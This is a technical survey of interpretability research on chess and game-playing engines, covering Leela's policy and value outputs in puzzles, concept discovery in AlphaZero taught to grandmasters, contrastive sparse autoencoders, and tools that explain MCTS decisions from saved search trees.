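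| Puzzles | Policy read from | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Last layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Last layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

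With one simulation, the engine plays the policy's first choice, so the last layer's scores of 0% and 100% follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles. With eight simulations, the engine already solves more than half of the forgotten puzzles. This is plausible because the right move has a median prior probability of 15.9%, about three times the sacrifice's in the earlier example, and the engine's temperature setting flattens the policy further.

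The last layer makes search slower to solve the forgotten puzzles. With the last layer's policy, the engine needs 32 simulations to solve slightly more of them than it solves with the layer 13 policy and 8 simulations. By 800 simulations, the two policies differ by less than one percentage point. On the solved puzzles, the last layer helps mostly when there is almost no search, since the engine already solves 98.6% of them with the layer 13 policy and only 8 simulations.

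So the choice of layer matters a lot for the network alone but very little for the full program with a normal budget. The same may be true of the look-ahead at the root, but the researchers didn't run the search with the weight in L12H12 cut.

### The right value, one move later

The search can correct the policy only if the values it collects are better for the right move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network gives a better value to the position after the right move than to the one after the move its policy chose. In the example with the queen on f1, the network gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the sacrifice and about a 99% chance of losing after the retreat to c8.

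At the puzzle position itself, the network's value output gives Black only a 1.4% chance of winning, so it does not reach this judgment there. The averages over both sets show the same pattern, but less strongly.

| Puzzles | Win, before the move | Draw, before the move | Loss, before the move | Win, after the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

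The policy and the value therefore make the same mistake at the puzzle position. They can also disagree, as in the AlphaZero position mentioned earlier. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports many such disagreements.

The low value in the forgotten puzzles is consistent with the policy. A position's value for a player who follows a policy π should equal the average value of the positions that its moves lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

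$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s_m)$$

This is the Bellman equation, with every value taken from the point of view of the player who moves in *s*. Sandmann and colleagues computed the right-hand side from the network's own outputs. The average winning chance in the forgotten puzzles was 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the network outputs directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the right move, which has a mean policy probability of 16.9% and, by the network's estimate, a 75.7% chance of winning. If the policy gave this move more probability, the average would rise. The match does not show whether one output causes the other, since both use the same activations.

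The network thus reliably recognizes the win only when it evaluates the position after the sacrifice, which the search supplies as a new input. To explain why the engine plays the sacrifice, an analyst would have to examine the network's activations in that position. Sandmann and colleagues measured the network's value for it but did not trace how the network computes that value.

Search helps much less when the network also misjudges the position after the right move. The self-play search missed the right move in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, although Stockfish confirms that the move wins in all of them. In most of these, the network rated the position after the right move as losing, and the search spent few visits on that move.

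## Finding concepts that separate chosen lines from rejected ones

Explaining why Leela plays the sacrifice in a forgotten puzzle requires examining activations at positions inside the search tree, but the tree holds hundreds of positions. Schut and colleagues use the search to choose which positions to examine. They compare AlphaZero's activations along the line it preferred with those along weaker lines from the same tree, and look for a direction in the network's activations that separates the two. Poupart tried a related idea on Leela with a different tool and had much less success.

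Schut and colleagues wanted to find chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach it to grandmasters. They illustrate this gap with an example from Go, move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues can't find such knowledge, because a researcher has to know a concept before training a probe for it. The method first appeared in the 2023 preprint. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is a revised account published in the journal PNAS.

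### From two lines to one vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that must be useful for some task and should contain nothing irrelevant. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in one layer of the network, written as a vector *v* with one number for each of the layer's activations. If *z* is the layer's activations for a given position, the dot product *v*·*z* measures how strongly the concept is present there. The method misses concepts that the network stores in a more complicated form.

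A static concept, such as having both bishops, is present or absent in a single position. The researchers were after dynamic concepts, which show up over a sequence of positions and give a player a reason to follow a plan. To find one, they run AlphaZero's search from a starting position and take the line it prefers, along with a weaker line from the same tree. They then solve

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every depth } t \le T$$

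Here *z*ₜ⁺ are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ are those after *t* moves of the weaker line, and *T* is the length of the lines. The researchers minimize the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, which pushes most entries to zero, to try to exclude irrelevant information.

The table illustrates what the calculation selects, using an invented layer with three activations. It gives each activation's value in the chosen line minus its value in the weaker line.

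| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| After two moves | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Only activation 2 is higher in the chosen line at both depths. If the chosen line must score at least 1 point more than the weaker line at each depth, the solution is *v* = (0, 2, 0), which gives the other two activations zero weight.

The minimum gap of 1 is an addition to the published formula, which doesn't include one. Without a minimum gap, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum, so the calculation would return only zeros. Schut and colleagues obtained useful vectors, so their program presumably had a similar requirement.

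The method also allows for plans to avoid something, such as losing a piece. The concept should then be weaker along the chosen line, which reverses the inequality. This only flips the sign of the solution, so the calculation can't distinguish between AlphaZero pursuing one thing and avoiding its opposite. A person has to decide which it was by looking at the positions.

One weaker line provides few constraints, so the researchers add other weaker lines from further down the tree. They follow the chosen line for one move and take a weaker line that branches off there, then repeat this after two moves, and so on until five moves before the end. If a concept matters only to the player carrying out the plan, they use only every second position.

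### When a line counts as weaker

AlphaZero sometimes prefers one line to another only slightly and for no particular reason. Schut and colleagues exclude such pairs. In the preprint, the two lines must differ by at least 0.20 in value "and/or" by 10% in visit count. A gap of 0.20 is a tenth of the value's full range, which is a substantial difference between two moves.

The "and/or" allows two rather different selections. A move can have more visits than another but a lower average value, particularly in a short search with a strong prior. If either gap is enough, some pairs may contrast a line the policy favored with one that had a higher average value but fewer visits so far.

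Even a clear difference between the lines doesn't guarantee a meaningful vector, because the problem has far more unknowns than constraints. Lines of 15 moves with weaker branches at ten depths supply at most 150 constraints, while *v* has 16,384 entries for the last layer of AlphaZero's body. With that much freedom, some vector will almost always separate the lines, even if they don't differ in any idea a chess player would recognize. Looking for the sparsest vector only partly reduces this freedom.

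The vector may also merely track the network's value for a position. Positions in the chosen line are usually better for the player, and the network computes this to produce its value. A vector that tracks the value could therefore separate the lines when the constraints cover only every second position, but not when they cover every position, because the value's sign flips with each turn. The method thus depends heavily on what the researchers do with the vectors afterwards.

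### Where the researchers looked

Schut and colleagues wanted to find sophisticated concepts, so they took positions from AlphaZero's games in which the policies of two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves without search. A concept that explains the stronger version's plan in such a position is likely to be one the network learned late.

To choose layers, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran the same network on 17,184 positions from each source and computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. At the last layer of the body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At a layer in the policy head, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The board inputs had almost the same rank, 728 and 730, so more varied positions in AlphaZero's games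 don't obviously explain the difference.

Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and take the result as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain ideas missing from human ones. A 3% to 5% difference is weak support for that conclusion, because rank counts every independent direction equally, including those that affect no move, and doesn't show that any of them corresponds to an idea. The result is a reasonable basis for deciding where to search, and they also use it that way.

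### Teaching the concept to a weaker network

The procedure produces many vectors, and most represent familiar concepts or apply only to the position they came from. Schut and colleagues keep a vector only if another program can learn from it.

They first collect prototypes, which are positions that exemplify the concept. For each candidate position, they run a new search and check whether the same vector separates the chosen line from a weaker one at every depth. They randomly split the positions that pass into a training set and a test set.

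The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that can play chess but hasn't yet learned the concept. The researchers pick the latest checkpoint whose top move matches the final network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train the student's policy to match the final network's on the training prototypes, then measure how often the two networks' top moves match on the test prototypes. For comparison, they train another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

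After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students played the test prototypes at a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play to reach. Students trained on random positions improved much less.

A student trained on the prototypes also improved more on random positions than a student trained on random positions did. Some of the benefit probably comes from the prototypes being instructive in general rather than from the particular concept. Prototypes chosen with an arbitrary vector would have been a stricter comparison, because they would have gone through the same selection process.

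This step removed 97.6% of the vectors. The PNAS article links this figure to the choice of student, which required agreement below 20%. The figure may therefore depend as much on how early in training the network began choosing the right moves as on how well a student could learn them.

The search supplied the lines, but the student learns only from the final network's policy, and the test measures the student's agreement with that policy. A vector can therefore pass even if the search would play a different move. It can also fail because the final policy doesn't reflect what made the search prefer the line, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

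### A numerical test of novelty

The remaining vectors might still describe ideas that every grandmaster knows. Schut and colleagues tested this by comparing whether AlphaZero's games or human games provide better components for reconstructing each vector. They didn't rely on opinion because any description in words will make a new idea sound like a combination of old ones.

A singular value decomposition turns the activations from each set of games into a list of independent directions, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. The researchers rebuild the concept vector from the first *k* directions of each list and compare the errors:

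$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector more accurately. A vector passes only if its score is positive for every value of *k* the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had survived the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

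The score measures how new an idea is in games, which is not quite the same as how new it is to players. Grandmasters may know an idea well but seldom play it because it is risky or strong opponents prevent it. The directions come from AlphaZero's network in both cases, so they describe how AlphaZero represents human games rather than how people think about them.

### Adding the vector to the activations

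A vector that separates the lines is only correlated with AlphaZero's preference. The preprint's amplification experiment tests whether a concept's vector affects play by adding it to the network's activations and observing how the network's choice of moves changes. Sandmann and colleagues later used the same kind of intervention to steer Leela away from safe moves, with random directions as a control.

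The amplification test covered only concepts that people had already labelled, from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess positions sorted by theme. It can support the general method of finding vectors but provides no direct evidence about the new concepts that the grandmasters later studied. The test also measured only the policy output. Whether amplifying a concept would change the move AlphaZero plays after a search remains untested.

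The same limit applies to how the researchers interpret the new vectors. They connected them to known concepts in a graph, based on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One vector had positive links to space (control of territory) and to recaptures. These links help a reader place the new idea among familiar ones, but they don't show that the network uses either concept to arrive at it.

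### What four grandmasters learned

For the final test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of ranked players, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round, and no two grandmasters had the same set.

In the first round, the grandmasters looked for the best continuation without help. In the second, they studied the same positions with the lines from AlphaZero's search. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third rounds at random, and they never described the concepts to the grandmasters or told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

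| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. (The article prints a gain of 6% for the fourth grandmaster, which doesn't fit 7 of 15.)

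In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and then retreated to e3. Four moves later, White sacrifices the queen for a bishop and a knight. This is a bad trade by the usual piece values, but White is still better because the pawn on h6 has weakened the black king's shelter. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept in the first round and two in the third.

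The examples make it plausible that there was something to learn, but with so few grandmasters and puzzles, we can't tell what it was or how much. If studying made no difference and ties were impossible, all four grandmasters would still improve by chance one time in sixteen. The third grandmaster's gain was only two puzzles, and the fourth's was one.

Schut and colleagues also analyze the results by concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result very unlikely to be due to chance. But that standard error is too small to fit the other figures if each concept counts as one observation. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be at most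 about 2.7 times its standard error, rather than the seven times implied by the published figures.

A larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The players may have improved because they got used to the format, or because the second round taught them to expect quiet, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in positions chosen without the concept vectors. The researchers made this comparison for the student networks, but there are few world champions to recruit for a second group.

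A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. That move is a sensible reference because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but in quiet positions several moves may be about equally good. A grandmaster could therefore score higher by learning to predict AlphaZero's moves without learning to play better. Having another engine grade the answers marked wrong, or having the grandmasters play the positions out, would have helped to show whether their play had improved.

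The concept vectors were used to choose which positions to group together, but the grandmasters never saw them. They learned from lines that AlphaZero's search had calculated. Their improvement doesn't establish that the positions shared a single idea. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common, and they call the study a proof of concept.

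Some later descriptions of the study are less careful. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which argues that people need new words for machines' concepts, cites it as a case in which researchers successfully taught such concepts to four grandmasters. The study does fit that argument in one respect, because neither the researchers nor the players found a short name for what they had learned.

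### Sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for every vector. Poupart's method instead learns a large dictionary of features at once with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few recognizable parts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which applies such autoencoders to networks trained on chess and Othello, defines the approximation as

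$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

where *h* is the list of activations, each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, *f*ᵢ ≥ 0 is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant offset. The autoencoder has many more features than there are activations, but only a few of them should be active at a time. An encoder calculates the *f*ᵢ from *h*, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild *h*.

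Training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstructed activations *ĥ*, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Training requires no labeled positions, and a researcher interprets each feature afterwards by looking at the boards on which it is most active.

Researchers use this method because they hope the features will be easier to understand than the network's own activations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives evidence for this in Leela's BT4 network, using transcoders. These are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, but they predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. Three chess players rated how consistent the boards for each feature or neuron looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. The transcoder features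 averaged 4.15, and the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05.

### Separating shared from differing features

Poupart wanted features that distinguish a good plan from a bad one. An ordinary sparse autoencoder isn't trained to find them. Two lines from the same starting position have most of the board in common, so most of its features would describe what the lines share, such as pawns that haven't moved.

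Each training example therefore combines two positions. One half holds the activations at the starting position, and the other half holds the activations at a position further along a line. A better line and a worse line give a pair of such examples with the same first half. Poupart divides the features into a group *c*, for what the pair shares, and a group *d*, for what differs, and adds the contrastive loss

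$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \lVert c^{+} - c^{-} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{+} \odot d^{-} \rVert_1$$

The plus sign marks the better line and the minus sign the worse one. The first term grows when a shared feature has different strengths in the two examples. The second term uses ⊙ to multiply each differing feature's strengths in the two examples, so it grows when the same feature is active in both. For example, a feature for a rook attack that occurs only in the better line adds nothing to the second term. A feature for a pawn that stands on the same square in both lines belongs in the shared group.

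Two more loss terms serve the same purpose. One trains the shared features to reconstruct the starting position on their own, and the other trains a linear probe to tell from the differing features whether an example comes from the better or the worse line.

The autoencoder represents 256 activations with 2,048 features, of which 73 are active on average. The active features account for 81% of the variation in the activations. The remaining 19% is lost and could include some of what distinguishes chosen lines from rejected ones.

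### Lines without a search tree

Poupart presents the method as an interpretation of Leela's network in combination with its tree search, and as an extension of Schut and colleagues' dynamic concepts. But the lines in the experiment don't come from a search tree. Poupart picked each move with a formula that uses only raw outputs of the network:

$$U(s,a) = \alpha\, V + \beta\, M + \gamma\, P(s,a)$$

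*V* is the network's value after the move, *M* is a bonus based on how many moves the network expects the game to last, and *P* is the policy's probability. The method chooses a move by looking one move ahead, then repeats this at the next position. The formula contains no visit counts or averages from deeper positions. To produce a worse line, Poupart removed the best move and sampled from the rest.

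This reduces the computation enough to run the experiment on 200,000 starting positions from games between chess engines. It also means the "better" lines may not be better. Poupart tested this way of choosing moves in matches against the policy alone, for four Leela networks of different strengths. All eight versions of the formula that Poupart lists had negative average scores across the four opponents, from −0.55 to −0.05. The best version, which weights the value and the policy equally and ignores game length, lost slightly to the two strongest networks and barely beat the two weaker ones.

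This result is a little surprising, because *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* found that a one-move search using a strong Leela network's value plays better than the network's policy. But that network was different from Poupart's and larger. In Poupart's networks, the value after one move seems to be a poor guide to choosing moves, and the labels for the whole experiment depend partly on it.

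### A weak signal, and a contradiction about where it lies

To test whether the features captured the difference between plans, Poupart trained linear probes to predict which kind of line a position came from. Precision is the share of positions labelled "better" that came from better lines. Recall is the share of positions from better lines that the probe labelled "better". The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

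| Features available to the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differing | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| All | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

If both kinds of line are equally common, as the pairing suggests, these scores correspond to an accuracy of 54% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that labelled every position "better" would reach an F1 of 0.667, higher than any in the table. The features therefore carry only very little information about the quality of a line.

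Poupart writes that the probe does better with the shared features than with the differing ones, but the table shows the opposite. The table fits the method's design, because shared features that were exactly equal in both lines could not help the probe tell the lines apart. Even if the table is right, the differing features do better by only 0.03, and Poupart gives no range of results over repeated training runs. This is slim evidence that the contrastive loss separated the two groups of features as intended.

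The low scores have several possible explanations. The labels are noisy, since the formula often ranks a worse move above a better one. The autoencoder may have discarded the relevant part of the activations. Or there may be no simple feature that marks good lines across thousands of unrelated positions, which would not surprise a chess player. Poupart reports no probe on the original activations and no comparison with the network's own value output. Either would help distinguish between these explanations.

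Inspecting individual features gave mixed results. One feature seemed to respond to the safety of pieces, and another to threats by a rook. Poupart says these examples were cherry-picked, and didn't test whether changing the features changes the network's moves. Other features were useless as concepts. One mostly responded to the a1 square, whatever stood on it, and another was active on almost the whole board in one line and inactive elsewhere. Of the shared features, 153 were active less than 0.1% of the time.

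Part of the difficulty is that the board in Leela's input flips after every turn to face the player to move, so the same arrangement of pieces produces quite different activations for White and Black. This makes it hard to compare a starting position with one a move later. Poupart suggests pairing only positions with the same player to move. Schut and colleagues' option of using every second position has the same effect.

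### Later work on features and concepts

Later research, from 2025 and 2026, uses better tools for finding features but has mostly returned to studying the network without search. No published follow-up appears to repeat Schut and colleagues' comparison of chosen and rejected lines from a real search tree, or to run Poupart's autoencoder on such lines.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* comes closest to fixing the weaknesses of Poupart's features. Besides asking for ratings, its researchers wrote explicit rules for what some features should detect and used positions to check how well the features matched them. A feature in the last layer is active on the square where the network's preferred move lands, with a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 78.7%. Tactical features matched their rules less closely. One for squares from which the opponent's queen threatens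 checkmate had a precision of 67.0% and a recall of 10.0%, so it misses most such threats and is sometimes active without one. The researchers attribute the low recall of some features to one rule being split across several features.

These features come from all kinds of positions, without any comparison between lines. A researcher could apply them to a chosen line and a rejected one from Leela's search and list the features that differ. This would avoid training a special autoencoder on noisy labels.

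*Playing Dumb* (November 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of different strengths. The autoencoders learned 16,384 features for each of the network's two transformer blocks. The paper identified features associated with known chess concepts and changed features in the second block to steer the network. The activations are averages over the network's eight input tokens, so the features describe the position as a whole and do not directly show where on the board something happens. Here too, the paper studies how the network chooses a move in one pass.

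*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to Schut and colleagues' decision to look in the late layers. The researchers studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They could read human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. This fits the idea that unfamiliar concepts are more likely to sit near the output. It could also mean that the later layers store familiar concepts in a form that the researchers' method reads poorly, a possibility that McGrath and colleagues raised for AlphaZero.

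Lomasov and colleagues also point out that Schut and colleagues analyzed only standard chess. The transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied drops from a rating of 2,750 to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start. It is unknown whether AlphaZero's new concepts would also apply in Chess960. A concept that did would be more likely to be a general idea than one tied to the usual setup.

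The method has attracted interest beyond chess because it needs no human labels. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a LessWrong post, relates it to representation engineering, in which researchers find directions inside a network and use them to monitor or control its behavior. The post also cites an argument that methods without labels should continue to work on systems that exceed human knowledge. The chess results offer some support for this argument, but deciding which vectors were meaningful was the hard part, and it required a strong teacher network, a large collection of games and four world champions.

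### How the search came to prefer the line

Both methods start with a line already judged to be better. Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's search to make that judgment, and Poupart uses a formula. They then examine what the network represents along that line. Their methods don't explain how the search distributed its visits or combined the values it collected, although those steps produced the preference.

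In the earlier example of a quiet move and a sacrifice, the quiet move has the most visits after 40 simulations, but the sacrifice has the most after 60. If the line with the most visits is treated as the chosen one, the constraints at 60 simulations are the reverse of those at 40. The method then returns the same vector with the opposite sign, even though the activations along both lines are unchanged.

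Choosing lines by their average value would avoid this reversal, but a move's average also includes simulations in which the opponent replied differently. Suppose AlphaZero rejects an attacking move because one of five replies refutes it. The reason is in the line with that reply. Contrasting the chosen line with a different line through the rejected move could yield a vector for king safety or piece activity that is unrelated to the refutation.

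The contrast also over-represents rejected moves that the search explored heavily. Comparing lines over many moves requires a weaker line that is deep enough, and the tree contains deep lines only below moves with many visits. If the policy gave a good move almost no probability and the search never tried it, the tree has no line to compare.

A more direct test would be to change the concept in every position the search evaluates and run the search again. If adding Schut and colleagues' vector to the activations moved visits from one line to the other, the concept would be part of the reason for the program's choice. The researcher could also change the policy output alone or the value output alone, to find out whether the concept affects which lines the search simulates or the values those simulations return. Neither Schut and colleagues nor Poupart ran this experiment. The visit counts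 and averages needed for it are already in the saved tree, and other researchers have tried to build explanations directly from them.

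## Explaining a decision from the recorded search tree

Several research groups have built tools that use a saved search tree to answer a person's questions in words or pictures. The tools build each answer from visit counts, averages and the positions themselves. They treat the network's priors and values as numbers attached to positions, without examining how the network computes them.

Researchers developed most of these tools for plain MCTS, which evaluates positions by simulating games instead of using a neural network, and some for assigning passengers to vehicles. None of the tests below used AlphaZero, Leela or KataGo, but those programs build search trees with the same structure, so an invented chess example can show what explanations such a tool could produce for their moves.

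### "Why not the capture?"

Suppose White can make a quiet rook move or take a pawn with the queen. The program runs 400 simulations with PUCT, using a constant *c* of 1.1, and plays the rook move. A player asks why it didn't take the pawn. The saved tree contains these numbers, with all averages from White's point of view:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's rook move | 0.80 | 388 | 0.12 |
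| White's queen takes the pawn | 0.20 | 12 | −0.18 |
| After the capture, Black moves the king | 0.85 | 3 | 0.30 |
| After the capture, Black's knight attacks the queen | 0.15 | 8 | −0.42 |

The first of the capture's 12 visits evaluated the position right after it and returned 0.35. The other 11 went on to one of Black's replies, so the capture's average is

$$\frac{0.35 + 3 \cdot 0.30 - 8 \cdot 0.42}{12} \approx -0.18$$

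Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, break answering such a question into two operations. Tree simplification picks the few moves and positions that matter, and subtree summarization condenses everything below them. Here simplification would keep the two White moves and Black's knight move, and summarization would replace the eight simulations below the knight move with their average. The answer is that taking the pawn lets Black's knight attack the queen, which leaves White's position worth −0.42, compared with 0.12 after the rook move. This is more informative than the capture's average of −0.18, which includes a king move that Black has no reason to play.

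The player may then ask why the position after the knight move is so bad. Suppose the line ends after a queen retreat and a rook move by Black, with White still a pawn ahead and no piece under attack. The network evaluated this final position at about −0.42. That value may reflect a real danger to White's king, or it may be an error, like KataGo's misjudgments of large rings of stones. The tree would contain the same number in both cases, so it can't explain the evaluation any further.

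Baier and Kaisers identified this limit in *Explainable Search* (2020), which proposed the research area. They argue that a full explanation must account for both the search and the network's evaluations. For instance, a tool could point out a move that the network first rated poorly and the search later found to be best, and explain both evaluations. None of the tools below does this.

Baier and Kaisers' own tool covers the search half, and was built for Connect Four and Breakthrough, a game in which players race pawn-like pieces to the far side of the board. A "why not" command shows the most likely continuation after the recommended move and after the player's alternative. It also compares how often the simulations below each move led to events players care about, such as the capture of a particular piece. Other commands compare the chosen move with all alternatives at once, or let the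 player move through the tree and ask the same questions further down. The tool turns confidence intervals into phrases such as "definitely worse" and "probably worse".

Some of this would need to change for AlphaZero. Its simulations don't play games out, so they would miss any event beyond the tree. The comparison also requires every node to be a board that a person can read, and MuZero's nodes aren't. Baier and Kaisers did not test the tool with users.

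*Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) addresses the simplification step, using information theory to shrink the trees of AlphaZero-type planners. It also reports that a program can compute basic quantities for an explanation while it builds the tree, with little overhead.

### What people rate as useful

A tool can describe a move using the search's statistics, features of the board, or both. *Explainable Search* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023), a different paper with the same main title, compared these options in SameGame, a one-player puzzle about removing groups of same-colored blocks. It also varied how much of the tree an explanation drew on. Twenty-two people, including 18 AI experts and 17 people new to SameGame, rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5. The table gives the average usefulness ratings.

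| Part of the tree | Search statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The line that follows the move | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Participants gave explanations that used only statistics the lowest ratings in every row, even though most participants knew AI well. A typical statistical explanation was that a move had the highest maximum score, 1,481, and that the search had evaluated it 3.3 million times. A board explanation listed changes such as larger clusters of one color. Each of the nine kinds of explanation appeared with a different board position, so some of the differences in ratings may come from the positions.

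Sironi and colleagues also wrote one deliberately misleading explanation, which gave disadvantages as reasons for the recommended move and advantages as reasons against the rejected one. It averaged 3.45 for usefulness, higher than four of the nine kinds of honest explanation. They suspect that its length made it seem complete and distracted people from checking it. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

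### Turning a question into a formula

A tool can make its answers checkable by translating a question into a precise statement and testing it on every relevant node. In *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, An, Baier and colleagues (2024) did this for a planner that uses MCTS to assign passengers to vehicles.

Computation tree logic is a language for statements about branching futures. Its main operators come in pairs. The first symbol of a pair says which paths through the tree the statement covers: A means every path, and E means at least one. The second says where on the path the condition has to hold: X means at the next step, F at some later point, and G at every point. For example,

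$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

means that in every future in the tree, the estimated drop-off time *t*ₑₛₜ is never later than the requested time *t*_d plus an allowance *t*ₐ.

The user fills in the blanks in a sentence template, such as one asking whether a given passenger will arrive late. The tool converts the sentence into formulas, checks the nodes of the tree against them, and records how badly each node fails. It then puts the results into another template. In one example, the answer is that the passenger arrives late in about 10% of cases, by 19 to 27 minutes. For a "why not" question, the tool checks whether the alternative breaks a hard rule, such as a vehicle's capacity, and then whether it causes delays.

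In a two-player game, a formula beginning with AG covers the bad moves of both sides, so "White always keeps the queen" would fail in almost any large chess tree. The question about the capture needs a formula like EX AX *p*, evaluated right after the capture, which means that Black has a reply after which *p* holds whatever White plays next. Nesting operators this way works for a fixed number of moves, but the logic has no operator for "Black can eventually force *p*".

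The check also covers only the futures that the search tried, so a formula about every path can hold because the search hasn't yet found an exception. Early in the invented search, when the tree contained only Black's king move after the capture, the formula "White never falls behind" would have been true, but it would have become false once the search tried the knight move.

An and colleagues asked 82 people to compare the tool's written answers with a map of the vehicles and with a drawing of the search tree. In all five scenarios, participants rated the written answers highest for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. About 60% of participants knew at least the basics of MCTS, and this group also preferred the written answers to the tree. The study didn't test whether participants could use the answers to predict the planner's choices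 or spot its mistakes, so it has the same weakness as the SameGame ratings.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up system that lets users ask questions in their own words. A language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes the logic needed to answer it. Ordinary code evaluates that logic on the tree, and a language model turns the result into prose. The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers, ran each three times, and scored factual consistency with FactCC, an automatic measure. On the first attempt, the score rose from 25.8% for Llama 3.1 alone to 67.9% with the logic, and from 42.3% to 72.1% for a GPT model. Measured similarity to the reference answers rose even more.

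The paper doesn't specify whether the plain language models received the search tree. If they didn't, they had to guess at its contents, and the comparison would be weak evidence of the logic's value. Even with the logic, more than a quarter of first answers were not fully factually consistent.

### Proven wins and other by-products of search

Both logic-based tools require someone to define the relevant variables for each new problem. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) wanted explanations for any of the more than 1,400 games in the Ludii system, including games that no expert has studied. They use common extensions of MCTS, which collect additional information during the search without game-specific knowledge.

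The most useful extension for explaining a move keeps track of proven results. For each position, the search stores the worst and best results still possible. A position is a proven win if at least one move leads to a proven win, and a proven loss if every move leads to a proven loss. In a Breakthrough example, the program ran 1,599 simulations and gave 204 visits to the move it played. The move's average was only 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would correspond to a 73% chance of winning. But the search had proved that the move wins within two turns, and the explanation could include this result.

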